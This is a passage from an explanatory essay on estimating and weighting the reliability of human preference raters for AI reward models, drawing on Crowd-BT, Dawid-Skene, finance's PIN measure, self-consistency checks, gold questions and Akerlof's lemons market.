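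Over many questions, a buyer with names would be right 90% of the time, because it would always side with the physician, whose weight of 2.20 exceeds the laypeople's combined 1.22. A buyer without names can do no better than follow the majority and toss a coin when the vote is tied, which is right 76% of the time. The laypeople's labels still help the buyer with names decide which questions to send to a second physician, because the first physician is right with probability 0.97 when all three laypeople agree and 0.73 when all three disagree.

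These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent. If the three laypeople all relied on the same article and would always have given the same label, their three labels count as only one. The odds on B are then 9/1.5, or 6, and the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.86. A buyer who counted the labels separately would give them three times the correct weight.

### Raters who are careful but uncertain

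Liu, Wang and colleagues' model of the coin-flipping rater matches a market with informed traders, except that even a careful judgement is random. A careful rater has an 18% chance of picking the other answer in the earlier Ramaphosa pair, while an informed trader never makes that kind of error.

A label's weight therefore depends on the pair as well as the rater. If careful judgements were always right, a rater who is careful 60% of the time would be 80% accurate, and each of their labels would have a weight of 1.39. On the Ramaphosa pair, this rater agrees with the majority of careful raters 69% of the time, so the weight is 0.80. On a pair that splits careful raters 55 to 45, the weight is only 0.12.

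Preference-learning methods that allow for unequal raters start from the same Bradley-Terry scores as ordinary reward models, then add a number for each rater in one of two ways.

### Reliability and rationality

Xi Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT in 2013. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula. Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^−z), so that the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). For a rater with reliability ρ, Crowd-BT replaces this with

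P(rater chooses 1) = ρ σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − ρ) σ(r₂ − r₁)

*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) interprets a reliability parameter of this kind as the probability that the rater behaves like a fully reliable one. Otherwise, the rater reports the opposite of what a fully reliable rater would. A reliability of ½ means the labels are random.

Although this looks different from flipping a coin, the two models are the same when ρ is at least ½. Since σ(r₂ − r₁) = 1 − σ(r₁ − r₂), the formula rearranges to

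(2ρ − 1) σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − ρ)

This describes a rater who judges carefully with probability ν = 2ρ − 1 and otherwise flips a coin. For example, a rater who reverses 20% of their judgements produces the same data as one who flips a coin on 40% of pairs. Crowd-BT's reliability is therefore (1 + ν)/2. This is the accuracy q from the market model, except that it is measured against a careful rater's judgements instead of the truth.

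The second approach multiplies the gap between the scores by a rationality parameter β:

P(rater chooses 1) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

The larger β is, the more closely the rater's choices follow the scores. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and with a negative β the rater tends to choose the worse answer.

The two models can agree on one pair and differ widely on others. The table shows the probability of picking the better answer for an ordinary Bradley-Terry rater, a Crowd-BT rater whose reliability is 0.8, and a rater whose β is 0.535. This β was chosen so that the last two raters match when the gap is 1.5.

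| Gap in scores | Ordinary rater | Reliability 0.8 | β = 0.535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 96% |

The Crowd-BT rater still gets a fifth of the most obvious pairs wrong, as someone who clicks without reading might. The β rater rarely gets those pairs wrong, so it better describes someone who reads both answers but can only see large differences. Neither describes laypeople who prefer fluent writing, because their errors don't necessarily become rarer as the gap in accuracy grows.

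Under the β model, if the gap between two answers is d but the buyer does not know which is better, the odds that a rater picks the better one are e^(βd), so the label's log-odds weight is βd. In the market model, by contrast, an order has the same weight whether the asset is worth slightly more than the price or much more.

Fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood applies these weights indirectly. Each label raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to β(1 − σ(βd)), where d is the chosen answer's current score minus the other's. A label from a rater with β = 0 has no effect, and one from a rater with a negative β moves the scores the other way. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) attributes the strong results of such models to this reduced influence of raters whose choices are nearly random.

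### Noisy raters or close answers?

In the β model, the probability of each choice depends only on the product of β and the gap in scores, so doubling every score and halving every β would change nothing. A rater with β = 1 facing a gap of 1.5 behaves like one with β = 0.5 facing a gap of 3. We can therefore infer from raters' choices that one rater is twice as consistent as another, but not whether a whole pool of raters is poor or the answers they compared were close.

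Developers have to fix the scale by convention. After each round of fitting, Shejole and colleagues shift the scores to average zero, rescale them to a standard size, and adjust every β to compensate. Reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a pool of honest raters with a few saboteurs looks the same as a pool of saboteurs with a few honest raters. To settle the direction, a buyer has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong, or check some answers independently.

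The choice of scale affects the trained model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling RLHF's penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. So when coin flips nearly halve a fitted gap, as in the earlier example, the language model learns from that gap as though the penalty were almost twice as strong, unless the developers adjust for this.

### Why one number per rater is not enough

Liu, Shi and Sun criticise models with a single β for each rater, because a physician may be excellent on medicine and little better than chance on tax law.

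Suppose a physician is right on 90% of medical pairs and 55% of tax pairs, and judges equal numbers of each. The physician's overall accuracy is 72.5%, which gives every label a weight of 0.97. The right weights are 2.20 for medicine and 0.20 for tax, so the single weight gives medical labels less than half the influence they should have and tax labels almost five times the influence they should have. If a tax lawyer with the opposite strengths disagrees with the physician on a medical question, single weights produce a tie, while separate weights for each subject give the physician's answer a 0.88 probability of being better.

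Liu, Shi and Sun describe two ways around the problem. A 2026 method estimates a separate β for each type of context, and a 2025 method makes β depend on facts about the rater, such as their background. Separate estimates leave fewer labels for each β, so a rater with 60 labels across 12 subjects has an average of only five per subject.

### When a noisier rater tells you more

To learn which of two answers is better, a buyer should ask the most accurate rater available at a given price. But a reward model also needs to learn how much better one answer is, because improving one quality of an answer may mean losing some of another. If a rater never makes mistakes, their choices alone don't show how large the difference is.

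*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which option A is only slightly better than option B. A perfectly rational rater always picks A, just as they would if A were far better. A rater who sometimes confuses similar options usually picks A but occasionally picks B, which suggests that the two are close.

Suppose 20 raters with β = 1 compare the same pair. About 12 will choose the better answer if the gap is 0.5, and about 19 will if the gap is 3. If instead some raters were perfectly informed and the rest flipped coins, the split would be the same for both gaps. Market noise follows this second pattern, so the balance of buy and sell orders in the two-value model shows the direction of the mispricing but not its size.

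The best rater for measuring a gap is neither the most accurate nor the least. Statisticians measure how much a label is expected to narrow an estimate by its Fisher information. Adding β to the formula that Liu, Shi and Sun give for comparisons yields

β² σ(βd)(1 − σ(βd))

for a gap of size d. This is largest when βd is about 2.4, at which point the rater picks the better answer about 92% of the time. If the gap is around 3, the ideal β is therefore 0.8. A label from a rater with β = 4, who would choose wrongly about six times in a million, carries only about one five-hundredth as much information about the gap's size.

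Barnett and colleagues worked out which rater a learner should ask, given what it already believes. When the learner has no idea which option is better, or is very unsure about the size of the gap between the options, a rater with a high β is more informative. When it is fairly sure which option is better and already has a narrow estimate of the gap, a rater with a β of about 1 can be more informative than one with a higher β.

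They tested this on a simulated restaurant guide that had to learn how much people valued cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. The 21 simulated raters had β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. In each of 100 runs, the guide asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants, sending each question to the rater whose answer was expected to improve its estimate most. This method did better than always asking the most rational rater, choosing a rater at random or always asking one with β = 1. The guide began with high-β raters, whose answers quickly showed which features people liked, then moved to noisier raters to learn how much each feature mattered.

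The guide knew every rater's β exactly, and the simulated raters followed the β model perfectly. Real raters have biases that the model leaves out, and errors caused by ignorance of the subject or a shared taste for long answers are weak evidence of how close two answers are. A buyer can also ask an accurate rater directly whether an answer is slightly or much better, which could remove the advantage of asking a noisier one. Choosing a worse physician to learn from their mistakes would make sense only if neither problem were serious and the buyer already knew which answer was right.

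Liu, Shi and Sun describe a 2026 method that chooses the question and the rater together. It lets β vary with the type of conversation, scores every combination of a conversation and a rater, and picks the combination that most reduces overall uncertainty about the reward model. Such a method could send a medical question to a physician and a tax question to a lawyer without anyone writing that rule.

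### Where weighting beats pooling

Shejole and colleagues compared methods on two sets of real judgements with independent answers. Raters picked the older of two faces in one set and the harder of two reading passages in the other. Ordinary Bradley-Terry pools everyone's choices, while Crowd-BT and the researchers' own β method estimate a number for each rater along with the scores. The percentages are the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

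| | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| β method | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Weighting gained only 0.2 points on the faces. The people who collected that data had already removed raters who failed questions with obvious answers, so there may have been few bad raters left to discount. On the passages, weighting gained up to two points, and the simpler Crowd-BT did best.

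The researchers then added artificial raters to the face data until they made up 44% of the pool. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen and some reversed their answers. Ordinary Bradley-Terry's results worsened sharply, while those of methods that estimate a number for each rater worsened much less. Weighting therefore seems most useful when a pool contains many bad or hostile raters. In simulations without hostile raters, pooling did comparatively well, and when comparisons were scarce, the weighted methods lost accuracy because they had too little data to estimate a number for each rater.

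Scarce data is a particular problem for log-odds weights. A rater who gets five test questions out of five right has an observed accuracy of 100%, which would give their labels infinite weight. The 2016 Bayesian paper avoids this by starting with a prior belief about each rater's reliability. If the buyer's prior is equivalent to ten earlier answers, six of them right, the rater's record becomes 11 out of 15 and the weight is 1.01. Crowd-BT instead stabilizes the items' scores. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), it adds an imaginary item and an imaginary perfect rater, who judges that the item wins once and loses once against every real item.

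### Correcting how raters use a scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the same caution to numerical ratings. Raters in the PRISM dataset scored answers from 0 to 100, and some were more generous than others or used more of the scale. PEBS takes the scores of an existing reward model and fits a straight line for each rater, with a slope and an offset, to predict that person's ratings. It then moves each slope and offset towards the average for all raters. A rater's own estimate keeps a share

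ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty of that rater's estimate. Suppose offsets vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² is 100, and one rater seems to score 20 points above average. If V is also 100, PEBS uses an offset of 10. With four times as many ratings, V would fall to 25 and the offset would rise to 16.

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting held-out ratings. The typical error was 25.5 points with one pooled line for all raters, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 with PEBS, a reduction of 8.58% from the pooled line. On PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful AI outputs are, the reduction was 9.66%. PEBS began to improve on the pooled line once a rater had given five ratings, whereas separate lines needed about 20 to match the pooled line. With about three ratings, PEBS did worse than the pooled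 line.

Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone reduced the PRISM error by 7.46%, and they still helped when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores. PEBS therefore mostly estimates how generously each rater scores, rather than how much the rater knows.

The correction also leaves the predicted choice between two answers unchanged, because a line with a positive slope keeps scores in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. The correction can still matter for training methods that use the size of a score. When Raj used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them, accuracy on pairs from new raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The 8.8-point gain comes from a single run.

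The method failed badly in some other tests. Raj tried it on ratings of how coherent answers were, grouped by prompt instead of by rater. It cut the error by 42% with a reward model built on Phi-3, but increased it by 171% with one built on Llama 3 and by 110% with one built on Yi. On MultiPref, where people gave ordered preferences instead of numerical scores, it improved predictions by only 0.47%. Even on PRISM, predictions became worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that PEBS pulls its estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, which could erase real differences if those people come mostly from underrepresented groups.

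### Weighting, discarding and checking

An earlier workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), observed that reward models often put too much weight on length and agreement with the user and too little on factual correctness, partly because raters cannot always check the facts. It changed the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how likely a rater's choice was to match their true preference. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods did. The method helps only if some raters can check the facts, because otherwise none of the labels depend on them.

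Many developers choose which labels to keep instead of estimating a weight for each rater. Discarding a label gives it a weight of zero, and reversing it gives it a weight of −1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested both on a very large scale, using human raters, AI judges and earlier reward models to decide which labels to trust in a collection of public preference pairs. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first reward model, while adding curated pairs kept raising its score. A model trained on 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture, or 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

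The main model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained on 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. Adding the pairs rejected during curation with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. The negative weights in the formula for independent raters imply that consistently wrong labels should be useful in this way, but the paper identified wrong labels pair by pair and did not estimate anyone's accuracy.

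The developers also tested what made human checking effective, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that could come from using different sets of pairs. Adding notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. When raters also had to follow a strict protocol, with search engines for factual claims and AI tools to run code, the gain was 3.2 points. The same people worked in all three conditions, so a rater's accuracy and the right weight for their labels depend partly on the tools the buyer provides.

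## How can experts be told from guessers without an answer key?

The weights in the last section depend on each rater's accuracy, which a label buyer usually has to estimate without an answer key. Similarly, orders in financial markets aren't marked as informed or uninformed, so finance researchers have tried to estimate the informed share from the orders themselves.

### Lopsided orders

Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman proposed the best-known method in 1996. It estimates the probability of informed trading, or PIN, which is the share of a stock's orders that come from informed traders. In their model, uninformed traders place an average of ε_b buys and ε_s sales every day. With probability α, some traders also have private news that day. They add μ orders on average, all of them buys if the news is good and all of them sales if it is bad. *Market Microstructure During Financial Crisis*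 (2016) gives an extended version of the formula, which in its basic form is

PIN = αμ / (αμ + ε_b + ε_s)

Suppose uninformed traders place about 40 buys and 40 sales a day, and informed traders add 40 orders on the 30% of days with news. A day with good news then has about 80 buys and 40 sales, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. A researcher can estimate α, μ and the two ε's by finding the values that make the recorded mix of balanced and lopsided days most probable, without knowing the traders' identities or the asset's true value. In this example, informed orders average 12 a day out of 92, so PIN is 13%.

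According to *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026), the probability of informed trading (PIN) is systematically lower for stocks with high trading volume. Heavy trading therefore does not necessarily mean that a market is well informed.

The main criticism of PIN is that orders can be lopsided, or unusually numerous, for reasons other than knowledge. *Market Microstructure During Financial Crisis* adds traders who react to past market returns instead of news. The basic model omits such traders, so it could misclassify their orders as informed. Duarte and Young argued in 2009 that PIN partly measures how hard a stock is to trade. Buys and sales often rise together in real markets, which the basic model doesn't predict because news in it adds to only one of them. A later variant called VPIN groups orders by trading volume instead of by day, and *ForesightFlow* (2026) notes that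 it has been both widely adopted and sharply criticized.

A label buyer could apply the same idea to votes. If 40 raters guess at random between two answers, the better answer gets 20 votes on average, and if 20% of their labels come from knowledge, it gets 24. But raters who have all read the same misleading article would also produce lopsided votes. PIN also describes a whole market, so a version for raters would measure how much the pool knows without identifying which raters to ask.

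### Whether later evidence agrees

A simpler test is whether prices later move the way a trader bet. When a purchase pushes the price up, the buyer probably had special information if the price stays up, and probably didn't if it soon falls back. Pinter and colleagues used a test like this to rank clients in the bond market.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) applies the idea to Polymarket, an online prediction market whose records show whether each trade was a buy or a sale. It uses a statistical model of successive trades to separate an order's lasting effect on the price from its temporary effect. Across 6,223 markets, the median lasting effect of a typical unexpected order was about 0.15 percentage points.

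A rater can be tested similarly, by checking whether later evidence supports the rater's early dissents. Suppose the majority of the first few raters is right on 90% of pairs, and another rater's errors are independent of theirs. If that rater is only guessing, the majority will turn out to be wrong in 10% of the cases where the two disagree. The figure rises to 31% for a rater who is right 80% of the time, and to 68% for one who is right 95% of the time. Even a good rater's dissents can therefore be wrong more often than right, so the buyer should compare their success rate with the guesser's 10% instead of with 50%.

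No published study appears to have scored preference raters in this way. The test would detect knowledge, since a careful rater who knows nothing would do no better than a careless one. But the later evidence has to come from outside the pool of raters, such as a specialist's review or code that turns out not to work. If it is only more votes from similar raters, the test rewards predicting the majority.

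### Accuracy from agreement alone

A buyer with no outside evidence can still learn something from how often raters agree. Suppose two raters make independent errors and have informed shares νᵢ and νⱼ, so that their accuracies are (1 + νᵢ)/2 and (1 + νⱼ)/2. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + νᵢνⱼ)/2. Therefore

2 × agreement − 1 = νᵢνⱼ

One pair of raters gives one equation with two unknowns, but three raters give three equations with three unknowns. Write c for 2 × agreement − 1. Multiplying the first rater's two values of c and dividing by the other one leaves only the first rater's share:

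ν₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose a physician agrees with each of two laypeople on 58% of pairs, and the laypeople agree with each other on 52%. The values of c are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The physician's ν² is 0.16 × 0.16/0.04, or 0.64, so ν is 0.8. Each layperson's ν is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2. The buyer can therefore infer, without an answer key, that the physician is right 90% of the time and each layperson 60% of the time.

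The calculation needs a lot of data because it divides by a small number. With 100 shared pairs, the laypeople's value of c has a standard error of about 0.10, more than twice the value. Even with 10,000 shared pairs, the standard error is 0.01, or a quarter of the value.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) deals with this by judging each rater against the two other raters whose labels are most strongly correlated with each other, so that the algorithm divides by the largest available number. Bonald and Combes proved that no method can have a substantially better worst-case error. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) instead divides the other raters into many pairs, makes an estimate with each pair, and combines the estimates into a confidence interval. Each estimate is better when the rater and the pair have judged more of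 the same questions.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make each layperson's ν −0.2. The β model has the same ambiguity of direction. Izbicki and Stern (2013), in *Learning with many experts*, resolved it in a more elaborate model by assuming that raters are right more than half the time on average and choosing the solution that agreed more with the majority vote.

This assumption fails for the pool of physicians and laypeople in the first section, whose average accuracy was 45%, so the method would choose the wrong solution. In that solution, laypeople are right 60% of the time instead of 40%, and physicians 10% instead of 90%.

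### When the weak raters share a mistake

Now suppose the two laypeople have read the same misleading article and agree with each other on 80% of pairs. Each layperson is still right 60% of the time and the physician 90%, and the physician still agrees with each of them on 58% of pairs. The value of c for the two laypeople rises from 0.04 to 0.60. The physician's estimated ν falls to √(0.16 × 0.16/0.60), or about 0.21, and each layperson's rises to about 0.77.

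| | Physician agrees with each layperson | Laypeople agree with each other | Physician's estimated accuracy | Laypeople's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 58% | 52% | 90% | 60% |
| Shared misconception | 58% | 80% | 60% | 89% |

The estimates have almost exactly reversed. This is the central weakness of methods based on consensus. Three independent raters with accuracies of 60%, 89% and 89% would produce the same agreement rates, so the buyer could not tell from these labels alone which description is true.

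With a fourth rater, the buyer could at least detect that something is wrong. Suppose a second physician joins, and the two physicians agree with each other on 82% of pairs. If all four raters made independent errors, the c between the physicians times the c between the laypeople would equal the square of the c between a physician and a layperson. The product is 0.64 × 0.60, or 0.38, but the square is 0.16², or 0.03. The buyer can now see that there are two camps whose members agree with each other too often, but not which camp shares a misconception.

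Scoring raters by how much they agree with each other could rank the most useful rater last. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) concluded that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from its members, because that person's judgements contain the most new information.

Some quality-control systems try to prevent dissent. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts which raters will disagree with the eventual majority on an image and cancels their assignments. In simulations, this removed 35% of repeat labels while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority's answers. The method assumes that raters are usually right, which is reasonable for questions such as whether an object is a pedestrian. On a medical question that most raters get wrong, it might cancel the physician's assignment. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting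 labels may contain useful information, but they measured success against the majority vote rather than the correct answers.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The most widely used consensus method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It estimates the right answers and the raters' accuracies together, since each would be easy to estimate if the other were known. In its simplest form, the algorithm works as follows:

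1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of pairs on which the rater matched that guess.
3. Convert the accuracies into log-odds weights, and use a weighted vote to calculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each label as correct with the probability from step 3.
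5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

With the physician and two laypeople whose errors are independent, the physician matches the majority on 82% of pairs and each layperson on 76%, so their first accuracy estimates are fairly close. When the physician disagrees with both laypeople, the first weighted vote gives the physician a 31% chance of being right. The next round raises this to 41%, because the laypeople's estimated accuracy has fallen further than the physician's. In the sixth round it passes 50%, and the physician begins to win these disagreements. With enough data and several hundred rounds, the estimated accuracies settle near 90% for the physician and 60% for the laypeople, and the physician's estimated chance of being right in these disagreements settles near its true value of 80%.

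If the laypeople share the misconception, the algorithm starts with 68% for the physician and 90% for the laypeople. It ends at 60% and 89%, the same values the three-rater formula gave.

The full version allows a rater's accuracy to depend on which answer is right. Jin and colleagues describe it as a table for each rater, with the probability of every response for every true answer. For example, it can represent a doctor who rarely misses a disease but often suspects it in healthy patients. With ten possible answers, the method must estimate 90 separate probabilities for each rater. Jin and colleagues consider sparse labels its main weakness, and one remedy they describe is to group similar raters and share information within each group. If each pair receives only one label, there is no agreement between raters for the method to use. The algorithm can also settle on a solution that is better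 than its neighbours but not the best overall, so later researchers developed better starting points than the majority vote.

Uneven difficulty can bias the simple version's estimates even if no raters share a misconception. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half so hard that everyone guesses. Each rater is right 75% of the time, and any two raters agree on 75% of pairs. The three-rater formula would then estimate everyone's accuracy at 85%, because it treats agreement on easy pairs as evidence of skill. Jin and colleagues describe a model called GLAD that reduces this problem by estimating each question's difficulty as well as each rater's ability.

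Both Dawid-Skene and the three-rater formula estimate how often a rater is right, which depends on knowledge and care together.

### Rescuing experts from the majority

Two methods try to find the right answer even when most raters get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the first in 2017. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

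The method's best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 70% say yes given that it is not. When asked to predict the share of people who say yes, someone who is unsure of the answer will predict between 70% and 95%, and someone who knows about Harrisburg will predict about 70%. The average prediction is therefore above 70%. Because fewer people say yes than the group predicted, the method chooses no, even though 70% of people said yes.

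A buyer could use this method to protect physicians' judgement from laypeople who prefer the more fluent answer, but the physicians would have to expect the laypeople's mistake, and each rater would have to answer an extra question. If nobody recognises the misconception, the method cannot correct it. The method can also favour a mistake made by a minority. If 10% of raters believe a false rumour that the other 90% have never heard of, the rumour will probably be surprisingly popular. The same may be true of an unusual taste. The method does detect knowledge when its assumptions hold, because careful raters who know nothing would not produce this pattern.

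The other method, described in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019), treats groups of ordinary questions as single "hyper questions". The algorithm takes a majority vote on the complete set of answers to each hyper question, then converts the winning sets into votes on the individual questions. Experts tend to give the same complete set because they know the answers, while guessers rarely match each other on every question.

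Suppose two experts always know the better answer and eight other raters flip coins. On a single pair, the majority is right about 75% of the time if the buyer breaks ties at random. A group of ten pairs has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there is less than a 3% chance that any two of the eight guessers will give the same one, so the experts' shared set will almost always be the most common.

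Real experts make mistakes, which limits how large the groups can be. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time would give identical answers to ten pairs only 14% of the time. Hyper questions also keep experts from being outvoted only when the guessers' answers are scattered. If the eight laypeople always choose the more fluent answer, they will all give the same set of answers and outvote the experts on groups as easily as on single pairs. The surprisingly popular answer could still be right in that case if the experts predict the laypeople's choices.

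### Asking the same rater twice

Many buyers check quality by comparing a sample of each rater's labels with an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied how many labels a buyer must compare when careful people can reasonably disagree. Their test has to distinguish a rater who judges every pair carefully from one who judges, for example, 80% of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest.

If p is the probability that a careful rater chooses the first answer and pₑ is the probability that the expert does, the rater and the expert agree with probability

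(1 + cν)/2, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Here ν is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully. On the earlier question about South Africa's president, careful raters choose the Ramaphosa answer 82% of the time. If the expert does the same, c is 0.41. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 66% of the time. If all the pairs were like this one, the buyer would need about 1,400 comparisons to keep the chance of failing a good rater and the chance of passing a bad one at 5% each.

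Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best possible test could do on four real datasets, even if it knew the true preference probabilities. On three of them, the buyer would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. The buyer would need far fewer on the fourth, from Skywork, because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the buyer reviews them weekly, experts would have to check a few hundred labels per rater every week. That is so much work that the experts might as well do the labelling, and the buyer would then need a way to assess them.

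The proposed alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which the rater judges some pairs twice without an expert's involvement. A coin flip matches an earlier label half the time, while a careful rater should nearly always repeat the same choice. The probability of a match is

(1 + ν(1 − δ))/2

where δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. With δ = 0.02, a fully careful rater matches 99% of the time and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 89% of the time. This gap is more than twice as large as the one in the expert check, and it does not shrink when the answers are close in quality. According to the formula, a buyer could repeat 60 pairs, fail anyone who changed more than two answers, and keep both kinds of error below 5%.

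In the researchers' simulations, self-consistency did better than even the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of mostly close pairs. The researchers simulated the repeated labels instead of asking people to judge pairs twice, so the true value of δ for preference raters remains uncertain. It could be much larger than 0.02 on close pairs, and raters who recognise a repeated pair may copy their earlier choice.

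A self-consistency check, which asks a rater the same question twice, tests for care but not knowledge. A layperson who always prefers the more fluent medical answer would pass. So would someone who always clicks the left-hand answer, unless the buyer swaps the two answers the second time. Having an expert review the ratings can detect knowledge, but only if the expert knows more than the rater.

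### Judging users by the model they prefer

A company that collects judgements from its chatbot's users can't control what they ask, so it can't easily make them answer the same question twice. *Users as Annotators* instead looks at how often each user prefers the stronger of two models. If fully attentive users prefer it with probability μ, a user who pays attention to a share ν of comparisons prefers it with probability

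½ + ν(μ − ½)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time and a half-attentive one 62% of the time. Without more information, we can't use the formula to separate ν, the user's attentiveness, from μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or attentive on only 20% of comparisons with μ = 1. The researchers therefore assumed that μ was known and the same for everyone, and suggested that a company could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons by engineers or language experts.

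The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person. The 20% of users who seemed least attentive were removed, and a model was trained on the remaining labels. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

| Attentive preference for the stronger model (μ) | All users | Filtered by the method | Filtered by true attentiveness |
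|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As the formula implies, the method had no effect when the two models were equally good.

Real users would also have different values of μ. A programmer might ask hard questions that only the stronger model can answer, while someone who wants a poem might find both models equally good. The programmer would seem more attentive even if both users read every word. The researchers suggest grouping similar users or accounting for the content of their questions. The score is meant to measure care, but it also depends on a user's knowledge, taste and choice of questions, so a low score may not mean that the user was careless.

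### Choosing questions with known answers

A buyer who knows the answers to a few questions can hide these "gold questions" among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* requires that their answers be certain, because a careful rater could otherwise fail, and that they look like the other questions, because raters will otherwise make an effort only on the gold ones. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred, since raters can more easily find ways around a smaller set.

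To find suitable questions, the researchers ran a reward model on a large collection of pairs and selected those where its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets, the tenth of pairs where the model was most confident matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that human experts then check the selection.

An experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, compared these questions with ordinary attention checks. Each person judged which of two answers was safer for nine prompts, two of which were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the others. For the rest, they included an instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the basic payment by getting both gold questions right. The table shows how participants did on the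 other seven questions.

| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, as the researchers expected. But each of the seven questions is worth 14 points, so even the larger difference is less than one extra mistake per person. With only 45 people in each half of the experiment, the realistic questions' four-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

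Gold questions of this kind mainly show whether a rater is careful, because almost anyone who reads the answers can tell which is safer. If a reward model selects the questions and was trained on laypeople's preference for fluent medical answers, it may also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A physician who chose the right one would then fail the test.

To detect knowledge, a buyer needs questions that careful laypeople often get wrong and whose answers come from a reliable outside source, such as medical cases with a confirmed diagnosis. If physicians get 90% of these right and laypeople 60%, about 96% of physicians and 5% of laypeople would pass a 20-question test with a pass mark of 16. The buyer would need a separate test to find experts in another field, such as tax law. If the raters split into two camps, the same 20 questions could also show which camp shares a misconception.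 The buyer could then estimate each rater's accuracy within the better camp from how often its members agree.

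## Do good raters leave the market for AI training data?

A label buyer can test only the raters who turn up. If the experts have already left for better-paid work, even a perfect test will find few of them. In a 1970 article on used cars, "The Market for Lemons", George Akerlof explained how this can happen. Sellers know whether their car is good and buyers don't, so every car sells at a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality and then the price.

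### One wage for experts and novices

Suppose an expert's hour of rating is worth $120 to the buyer, and the expert will not work for less than $80. A novice's hour is worth $20, and the novice will work for $15. A buyer who could tell them apart would gladly hire both. A buyer who can't has to offer everyone the same wage, and competition with other buyers pushes that wage up to the average value of an hour. If a share s of the raters are experts, this is

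120s + 20(1 − s) = 20 + 100s

The wage reaches the experts' $80 minimum only if s is at least 0.6.

| Share of experts | Average value of an hour | Who stays | Final wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $100 | Everyone | $100 |
| 60% | $80 | Everyone | $80 |
| 50% | $70 | Novices | $20 |
| 20% | $40 | Novices | $20 |

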